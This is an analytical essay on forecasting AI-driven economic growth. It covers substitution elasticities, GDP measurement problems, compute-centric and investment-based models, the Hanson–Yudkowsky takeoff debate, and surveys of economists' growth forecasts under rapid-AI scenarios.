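The economist Phil Trammell doubts that forecasters should count tasks at all. On an Epoch AI podcast, he described a job whose two tasks are emailing someone about a problem and then discussing it with them on a call. An AI can write the email, but the worker would then have to study it before the call, so writing it herself is quicker. A task-based forecast would predict that AI doubles her productivity, when it actually changes nothing until AI can also handle the call. If many jobs are like this, growth would respond to AI later than the models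 predict and then more suddenly.

### Output that the AI sector uses itself

The elasticity of substitution describes what buyers will pay for AI output, so it matters less for output that the AI sector keeps for its own use. For example, robots that build robots don't become less productive when consumers have all the AI services they want.

Suppose the AI sector in the example faces an elasticity of 0.5 and needs to buy a tenth of its inputs, such as copper and human repair work, from the rest of the economy. Its output doubles each year, but the relative price of that output falls to about a quarter of the previous year's. Its sales therefore buy about half as many outside goods as the year before, while it needs twice as many. Investors could cover the gap for a while, but the sector's output would eventually stop doubling.

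If the AI economy needs nothing from outside, it can keep doubling even if prices fall so far that people would pay almost nothing for more AI services. The exception applies only to the extent that the AI economy is decoupled from the human economy, so its falling dependence on human labor matters for this forecast too.

New robots and factories count as investment, which is part of gross world product (GWP). A self-sustaining AI economy would therefore raise GWP even if people consumed none of its output. The size of the increase would depend on the price of its machines, which might be hard to determine if AI companies traded only with one another. The owners might still value the machines highly because they could later switch them to making things people want.

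### The size of today's AI sector

Gross world product (GWP) is about $100 trillion a year, the round figure Davidson uses in his full compute-centric report for Open Philanthropy. An AI sector that made up 1% of GWP would produce about $1 trillion a year, and each $100 billion of AI revenue is about 0.1% of GWP.

Estimates of the AI sector's size depend on where the forecaster draws the boundary. When Davidson wrote his report, published estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, or 0.01% to 0.1% of GWP. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a much wider boundary, treating all the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in 2022 as AI investment. They infer that the sector was already producing about $870 billion a year, close to 1% of GWP, but the spending they count includes warehouses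 and ordinary cloud computing.

A tenfold error in the starting share moves every date in the perfect-substitutes example by about three and a half years. If the sector starts at 0.1% of GWP instead of 1%, growth passes 10% after 6.6 years instead of 3.1. If it starts at 2%, growth passes 10% after two years. Changing s from 2 to 0.5 has a much larger effect, because it prevents the acceleration.

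The growth rate also has to match how the sector is defined. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the wide sector produces about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027, less than three times its 2022 output. Doubling its 1% share every year would therefore greatly overstate its growth.

Forecasters also need to convert revenue to value added, which is revenue minus what a company pays its suppliers, before comparing it with GWP. If an AI company earns $10 billion and pays $6 billion of it to a cloud company, adding their revenues together counts the $6 billion twice.

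### What GDP misses

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth across all products, weighted by how much people spend on each. When a product becomes very cheap, it gets very little weight.

The choice of prices can change the result a lot. In the example with s at 0.5, AI output grows 32-fold in five years and everything else grows 16%. Total output grows 47% when valued at prices from the start of the period, but only 16% at prices from the end, because AI output has become almost worthless by then. Statistical agencies reduce this problem by comparing each year with the next and linking the results, but AI output still counts for less as it gets cheaper.

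Trammell argues that the problem isn't limited to prices and that "real GDP is not a quantity". He imagines the Golden Horde, a Mongol state, with horses as its only consumer good. People there ride horses, drink their milk and use their skins. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would make someone as well off as a middle-class American today. Yet if an index doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, enough horses will push it above the value it assigns to the American's consumption.

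New products create this gap, and a single index can't fully capture it. An economy that grows 30% a year by making more of today's goods would be very different from one that grows 30% a year by inventing new ones. Forecasters who use GWP should therefore also forecast a few physical quantities, such as electricity generation or the number of working robots, which mean the same thing before and after a takeoff.

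GDP also doesn't show how much risk people will accept in exchange for growth. In standard models, richer people usually give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose. But Trammell thinks very desirable new products could have the opposite effect. If AI led to immortality pills, for example, people might accept a higher chance of disaster to get them sooner. A forecast that assumes societies will slow AI down as they get richer could therefore be wrong even if its GWP figures are right.

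### Models that link the systems

Hanson's 2001 model, the simplest of these, links economic growth to progress in computing. Its jump to around 40% growth depends on machines being able to do most jobs and on computing still improving at about that rate.

Davidson's compute-centric model has more links. It defines effective computing power for the largest training run as

effective computing = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

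Research improves software and chips, and a bigger economy can spend more on both research and training. Better software, better chips and more spending on training produce AI that can do more tasks, including research, which speeds up every part of this feedback loop.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective computing to train as AI able to do 20% of them. If only human investment drives progress, effective computing grows about threefold a year, and the takeoff lasts eight years. A more careful calculation of human investment lengthens this to about 12 years, but adding AI's contribution to research and output shortens it to five. When Davidson varies the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median takeoff is about three years, with an 80% range from under a year to more than 12.

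The result depends heavily on the size of that 10,000-fold gap. Davidson considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible, which gives takeoffs of two to 16 years in the simple version without AI's help. The model also leaves out most delays between developing an AI and putting it to work, so it's better for forecasting when AI could do the work than when GWP will rise.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, also makes production depend strongly on the share of tasks that AI has automated, so Trammell's example of the email and the call applies directly to GATE. He finds such models insightful but less useful than he once thought. One reason is that economists started building them when detailed data on the tasks in each occupation became available, and they might have divided work up differently if they had had other data.

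*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one industry helps research in others. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps people design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every industry. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

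In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of research and production in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. So the loops can become explosive before AI automates most of the economy, which seems to contradict Jones's view that most weak links have to disappear first. Much of the disagreement is about how fast automation advances. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI automates tasks quickly enough, while Jones and Tonetti base their automation speeds on the last several decades.

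Most of these models also assume that research speeds up without limit as the number of researchers grows. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because however many engineers a company sends to improve an assembly line, they can make only so much progress in five minutes. But he thinks progress could also be faster than the models predict. Large teams are slow partly because people find it hard to share what they know, and AI researchers might avoid this if developers built larger minds instead of adding more separate workers.

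Trammell also mentions that weaker incentives to invest in research could limit growth. Companies invest in research because they expect to profit from the result for a while before a competitor improves on it. AI companies already lose customers quickly when a rival releases a better model. If AI made every invention obsolete within weeks, investors might have less reason to fund the next one. Trammell still thinks a shortage of researchers better explains slow growth, if he has to choose one explanation.

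### What investors seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter assume that large technology companies spend only what they expect to earn back, and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify that spending.

The companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2,450 billion, including forecasts and estimates for the last two years. In the model, this pays for one year's wear on the old equipment, an immediate expansion and three years' wear on the larger stock. If the stock grows by a factor of m, then

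155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m = 2,450

which gives m of about 2.7. In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so AI productivity must have risen 2.7-fold too.

They then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
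| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They estimate from stock prices that each year after 2030 has about a 4% chance of bringing another jump. The AI sector would then grow by about 7% a year on average, though in most years it wouldn't grow at all.

The results depend on the companies being right, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. They could be wrong, as telephone companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win a market that can't support them all. The implied productivity gain is large even for each company alone, from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, but the companies could all be making the same mistake.

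The model also adds AI output to everything else, which treats the two as perfect substitutes. AI starts with 3.1% of output, and three jumps (the original and two more) multiply its output about 20-fold, which adds 58% to GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, s, were 1, the same increase would add about 10%, and if s were 0.5, only about 3%. Still, companies would have little reason to invest this much if they expected AI output to lose its value so quickly. Their spending is some evidence that the elasticity is well above 0.5, although each company could also be counting on taking customers from the others.

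A similar assumption affects estimates of the dollar value of AI workers' output. Wachter and Wachter interpret a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. This estimate values every extra worker at today's wages and comes to $52 trillion, or about half of world output. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that all the physical work stays as it is, and it gives a gain of only about 20% from an infinite supply of cognitive work.

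### Weighting the systems

Nobody knows the right elasticity or how soon machines could run a supply chain alone, so a forecaster shouldn't choose one case and ignore the others. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Start every system in the same year, with a size and growth rate that describe the same thing.
2. Estimate how long the AI sector can keep growing at its current rate before it runs short of chips, electricity or money.
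3. Assign probabilities to different ways of combining the outputs, from weak links that persist to an AI economy that needs nothing from outside.
4. Work out whether the event happens in each case, and add up the probabilities of the cases where it does.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether world growth will exceed 10% within ten years, starting from the 1% AI sector. The probabilities here are illustrative:

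| Case | Probability | World output after ten years | Growth first exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak links persist (s = 0.5) | 60% | 1.4 times | Never |
| Partial replacement (s = 2) | 25% | 2.2 times | After 6.7 years |
| Perfect substitutes | 15% | 11.6 times | After 3.1 years |

If the AI sector is certain to double every year, the probability is 40%. If the yearly doubling has only a 70% chance of continuing for 3.1 years and a 50% chance of continuing for 6.7 years, the probability falls to 15% × 70% + 25% × 50%, or 23%.

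Averaging the cases would be misleading. Average world output after ten years is about three times today's, but output isn't close to that level in any of the cases, and most of the average comes from the least likely case.

AI's share of spending is probably the best early evidence about these weights. After two years of doubling, the share would be about 3.7% with perfect substitutes, 1.9% with s at 2, 1% with s at 1 and 0.3% with s at 0.5. World growth would range only from about 3% to 7% across these cases, and wars or recessions could easily hide the difference. If a 3–4% share was four times as likely with perfect substitutes, and twice as likely with partial replacement, as with persistent weak links, observing it would raise the probability of perfect substitutes from 15% to about 35%.

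The share has to keep rising for several years to be convincing, though, because a new product starts from nothing and always gains share at first. The share of income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have been wrong for the next 25 years.

The rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks is harder to measure, but it could show whether the weak links are disappearing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth barely accelerates if this rate stays at 1.7% a year, but explodes if it rises to 4% and stays there. If chip and robot production came to depend less on human labor, that would be a reason to give more weight to a separate AI economy. This could happen while AI's share of consumer spending was still small.

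Large write-offs of datacenters would count against fast growth, especially if customers had stopped paying for more AI. If an electricity shortage caused the write-offs, the forecaster should expect the doublings to end sooner but keep the same elasticity.

Low interest rates are only weak evidence that investors have ruled out a takeoff. People who expect to be much richer usually save less, which pushes interest rates up. But a future that depends on AI is also very uncertain, so people want more safe savings, which pushes safe rates down. Wachter and Wachter find that, with typical attitudes to risk, safe interest rates would rise by only about half a percentage point even once AI dominated the economy, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares would rise by about three percentage points.

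## Why forecasters keep choosing different systems

Two forecasters can agree on every formula and still forecast growth of 3% and 100%, if the first expects weak links to persist and the second expects an AI economy to need nothing from outside. Many people on both sides have explained their reasons to each other, but few have changed their minds. Cotra, who has spent the last couple of years talking to people across the whole range of views, suggested in her 80,000 Hours interview that each camp's outside view also explains why the other camp is wrong.

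### How each camp explains the other's mistake

People who expect slower change extrapolate from the last 150 years of roughly 2% growth. Their view also fits the ordinary experience that projects nearly always take longer than planned. Cotra cites Hofstadter's law, the observation that things take longer than you expect even when you account for the law itself.

This camp explains forecasts of explosive growth by saying that people always think the latest invention will be a revolution, and that the revolution never shows up in the growth statistics. Someone could have made a similar case that television would cause explosive growth. A skeptic can therefore reasonably doubt a story about robots building robots without finding a particular error in it.

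People who expect faster change extrapolate from the acceleration of economic growth over the last 10,000 years, which they think AIs and robots could restart. They think skeptics always assume that some bottleneck will hold growth down. The bottlenecks skeptics name are often reasons to expect growth below 1,000%, but not growth as low as 2% or even 10%.

Both explanations are reasonable, but they make it hard for either side to persuade the other, because one has learned to distrust detailed stories about how growth could speed up and the other has learned to distrust lists of obstacles. Cotra says that she leans towards the side that expects faster growth and that her account may not be perfectly balanced.

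Policy views may make people even less willing to change their forecasts, because they would probably also have to change what they campaign for. Cotra finds that people who expect faster change are much more worried about AI. Those who want to speed AI up often think its benefits would otherwise take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like it to take 35. People who want to slow AI down think it could overturn society in a few years or less, and would like that change to take perhaps 10.

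### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The pattern goes back at least to 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog they then shared. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson describes Yudkowsky's view that an AI able to redesign its own mind could go from an unnoticed basement project to taking over the world, perhaps in a weekend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a wider range to him, from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

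Hanson extrapolated the whole economy. He looked at the three times the world's overall capacity suddenly began to grow much faster: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. These events were very rare, and each spread its gains more evenly than the last. He thought the jumps in growth came mainly from better ways to share innovations. If the next one is similar, a single project is unlikely to leave everyone else behind.

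Yudkowsky extrapolated the growth of a single AI that improves itself. He used the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans as his main precedents because each changed the basic process that produces new designs. He saw little reason to expect a mind that could rewrite itself to grow like an economy of farms and factories.

Hanson was predicting fast growth, since his growth modes point to an economy that doubles every few weeks. The two men disagreed about whether the whole economy would speed up together. Economists who expect 2.5% growth and futurists who expect 30% or more are now arguing about a different question, but their disagreement also starts with the choice of system.

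### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky complained that conversations about AI takeoff turn into "reference class tennis", in which each person answers an analogy with another analogy. One side says takeoff will be slow because it's an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because it's an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

Forecasters who agree on a broad class can still disagree about which examples in it to compare with AI. AI is certainly an invention, but computers took decades to become very useful, while nuclear bombs went from impossible to destroying a city in a day. Christiano and Yudkowsky both tried to avoid arguing over such comparisons, but neither fully succeeded. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano preferred examples that improved gradually, such as chess engines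 and ships. Yudkowsky preferred Bitcoin, the Wright brothers' airplane and AlphaGo, an AI that was suddenly much better at the board game Go than earlier programs.

Forecasters have used human evolution to argue both for and against a sudden AI takeoff. Chimpanzees and humans separated about 7 million years ago, a small fraction of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, so the comparison suggests a sudden takeoff. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so a small change could have a huge effect. AI companies are already trying to make AI useful, so they are less likely to leave such an easy improvement untried.

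Hanson proposed that forecasters choosing among analogies should prefer concepts that a large research community has already found useful on related problems. For AI growth, that mostly means growth economics. The rule is sensible and excludes many bad analogies, but some growth economists' models predict explosive growth and others don't. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the differences to assumptions such as which tasks AI can do, how quickly it spreads and whether innovation also speeds up.

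Hanson also suggests a base rate. Many dozens of factors have helped or hindered growth over the last few million years, but overall growth has jumped only three times. Suppose there were 60 factors and three of them caused the jumps, so that a new factor has a 5% chance of causing another. If factors like AI are ten times as common among the causes of jumps as among the other factors, AI's chance rises to about 34%. Both the 60 and the ten are made up. The tenfold adjustment accounts for most of the 34%, and we can't estimate it from history because no earlier technology could replace human workers altogether.

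Yudkowsky's alternative was to stop using analogies and reason about how AI would work. Transistor density used to double about every 18 months with human engineers doing the work. If those engineers thought a million times faster and nothing else limited progress, a doubling would take about 47 seconds. This is a good argument against treating the old rate as a law of nature, but it's much less useful for predicting the new rate, because the engineers would soon be waiting for factories and experiments. Skeptics expect this kind of reasoning to leave out such delays.

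A better rule is to ask what caused growth in each reference class and whether that cause still applies. By this rule, the last 10,000 years are a better guide than the last 150 only if more output can once again lead to more workers. Forecasters could still disagree, but about how much of the work AI can do and at what cost rather than about which analogy to use. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots is an example, and evidence could eventually resolve it.

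### Different meanings of AGI

People also use the same words for very different technologies. In 2024 Cotra was on a panel of about ten people at DealBook, a conference in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do and asked who thought it would probably arrive by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands. A few questions later, eight of the ten said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years.

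At least five people must have given both answers. Both could be true, because people might keep working if computing were scarce or customers preferred human staff, but the panelists didn't defend them that way. When Cotra asked about the tension, they quickly backed away from the moderator's definition, and some suggested that we more or less have AGI already.

This makes AGI seem less important than it would be under the stricter definition. If today's chatbots count as AGI and the economy has hardly changed, then AGI doesn't seem to change much. Cotra thinks many people now expect AGI by 2030 but still expect the next 25 years to bring roughly as much change as the last 25. She thinks there's a good chance the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

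### Whether economists accept the premise

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) that training in economics can make full automation harder to imagine. He defines AGI as chips, software, electricity and robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. Economists divide inputs into labor and capital, and he thinks those words carry assumptions that would not hold with AGI.

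In a standard production formula where capital accounts for 30% of production, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. An economist who thinks of AGI as a better kind of machine will expect something like the first result. Byrnes thinks a growing population is a better comparison, because extra people increase both demand for almost everything and production of it.

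In the comments on the post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a professor of economics agreed with the post and said that fellow economists typically assume, without stating it, that AI will always be a tool. Another commenter disagreed, and thought economists ignore AIs that start their own businesses simply because they don't expect AI to be capable of it, which would make the disagreement about technology.

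Byrnes answered that he objects to economists who never consider such AI, not to those who consider it and predict that it won't arrive soon. He thinks the former are so sure certain things don't happen in real economies that they treat AGI's strange consequences as proof that the idea makes no sense. When someone suggested that the real issue was doubt that superintelligence would arrive in the next decade, he replied that people routinely worry about the climate in 2100, and that anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would find it hard to ignore.

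His evidence is mostly conversations and reading, and he accepts that many people outside economics dismiss AGI too. The criticism doesn't apply to economists such as Trammell and Korinek, who model full automation explicitly. It may explain why some economists dismiss AGI quickly, but that doesn't show they are wrong.

Coey gives a more specific reason why the two groups fail to address each other's arguments. A growth economist would have recognized all the parts of Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model ten years ago, and its estimates come from more than 40 years of data, which is reasonable for measuring past automation. AI optimists think the last three to five years contain new information that should change the model itself. For example, AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries or choose better experiments, so the same research effort would produce more ideas.

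Optimists therefore complain that the economists' forecast, though careful, describes a world in which AI resembles earlier technology, while economists complain that their critics haven't built a model of their own. Both complaints have some merit. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario is just below the threshold for explosive growth, so even a modest change of this kind could matter a lot.

### What forecasters expect if AI can do most work

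If economists mainly doubted that powerful AI would arrive, they should forecast very fast growth when asked to assume it does. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average to complete.

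Respondents forecast US growth first from their actual beliefs, then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a human, but respondents could still assume that regulation or other obstacles would delay its use.

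Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years to 2030 or 2050:

| Group | 2030, actual beliefs | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, actual beliefs | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
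| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast came close to 30%, even for 2050 under the rapid scenario. The economists were less certain under that scenario, and their median estimates implied an 80% chance of growth between 1% and 7%.

In the survey summarized in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They also cited aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh those problems. Some doubted that US GDP would still mean much, because industry might move into space or the United States might no longer exist.

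Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about AI rather than economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

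That last figure is so small partly because most respondents thought the scenario would make little difference. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 20% adds only 0.1 points to expected growth. If it meant 30% growth instead of 2.5%, the same change would add almost 3 points. So Cunningham could be right about people who expect powerful AI to transform the economy, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

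The forecasts for 2050 have another weakness, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists could both assume rapid progress by then but disagree about the next 20 years of AI, and the analysis would count this as disagreement about economics. Respondents who departed from the scenarios tended to assume slower progress in robotics, which a self-reproducing AI economy needs most. The researchers suspect that displaying historical growth data prominently may have kept forecasts close to past growth rates.

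The sample is also limited, since only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey and just two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known. The survey is still good evidence that economists' caution doesn't come only from doubts about AI's abilities, because many kept most of that caution after assuming those abilities. It's weaker evidence about what they would predict if machines could run a whole supply chain alone.

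Two other surveys had broadly similar results, according to Karger and colleagues. In February 2026, members of the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the original respondents had, but made about the same economic forecasts. In a 2025 Clark Center poll, leading economists mostly agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

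### How much of the gap comes from GDP

Some futurists may say "growth" when they mean physical change. A commenter on Wiblin's post who raised this problem thought most economists would accept that AI could raise energy use a thousandfold if it made fusion power work, but wouldn't expect measured GDP to rise as much. Once AI made ordinary goods cheap, people might spend much more of their money on things that are valuable because few people can have them, such as a house on the best street.

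The survey gives some reason to think this explains only part of the gap. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. They also expected AI to use 15% of US electricity. Neither figure depends on how statisticians adjust for prices, and neither suggests an economy run almost entirely by machines. (The electricity figure is a share, though, so it doesn't rule out a large rise in the total.)

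Forecasters also disagree about which event matters. Yudkowsky accepts that progress could look smooth on the right measure and still feel sudden. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, for example, going from 5 to 15 might lead to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society. A forecaster who watches research benchmarks and one who watches the economy could then describe the same history in opposite ways.

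### Observations that would separate the camps

Data on world output won't settle the disagreement soon, because almost everyone expects normal growth for the next few years. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth by 2045 a 20% chance, and thinks normal growth through 2028 is 95% likely if the slower camp is right and 90% likely if the faster camp is right. Seeing normal growth through 2028 would lower the forecaster's 20% only to about 19%.

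An observation is more useful if the camps expect different results. Cotra suggests measuring output at the places that have adopted AI most heavily, such as a solar panel factory where AI might help make panels faster or better. She cares most about the industries that produce AI itself, including chip design, chip manufacturing and chipmaking equipment. The faster camp expects growth to take off when AI can do all of this work.

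AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) proposes tests based on wages, adoption and scientific productivity. The wage test comes from a disagreement between the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He expects AI to do little of the hard work. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep mastering harder tasks.

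Neither camp has agreed to the predictions below, but they follow fairly directly from each camp's arguments:

| What to watch | If the slower camp is right | If the faster camp is right |
|---|---|---|
| Solar factories that use AI heavily | A one-time gain, then ordinary improvement | Large gains every year, which also spread to new factories |
| Chip and chip-equipment factories | Human experts remain essential, and new factories take about as long to build | Factories need fewer experts each year and open sooner |
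| Wages | Pay falls in easily checked work but holds up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople | The difference narrows as AI takes on harder work |
| AI in health care | Adoption levels off because of licensing and liability | Adoption keeps rising as rules and companies adapt |
| Scientific research | Discoveries still depend mainly on the number of researchers | Discoveries rise with computing, even if the number of researchers doesn't |

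A single good year in a factory wouldn't be enough. If AI raises one factory's output by 50% once, while another's grows by 20% every year, the first is ahead for two years, but by the third its output is 150% of the starting level and the other's is 173%. Solar panels were also getting cheaper long before today's AI, so researchers would need to compare factories that use AI with similar ones that don't.

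Evidence that AI speeds up software development is less decisive, because the slower camp can accept it and still expect physical work to hold back the economy. But if AI failed to speed up even software, that would count against the faster camp. In an early METR trial, developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although Cotra didn't expect this to last. She also wants to know what share of code changes at AI companies are both written and reviewed by AI, since human approval limits how fast the work can go.

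Some of the most useful evidence may stay private. AI companies don't want competitors to know how quickly they are making discoveries, and disclosing a disappointing rate could scare investors. When Cotra asked for research proposals in late 2023, she received many for AI benchmarks but far fewer for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and trials. She has high hopes for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks people with different long-term views to make specific near-term predictions and checks who was right.

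If chip factories began doubling their output every year with fewer workers, that would be strong evidence against the slower camp. Seeing no such change by 2028 would be much weaker evidence against Cotra's side, because she doesn't expect AI to beat the best experts at all remote work until the early 2030s. The evidence against her side would be stronger if factories still needed about as many people a few years after such AI arrived.
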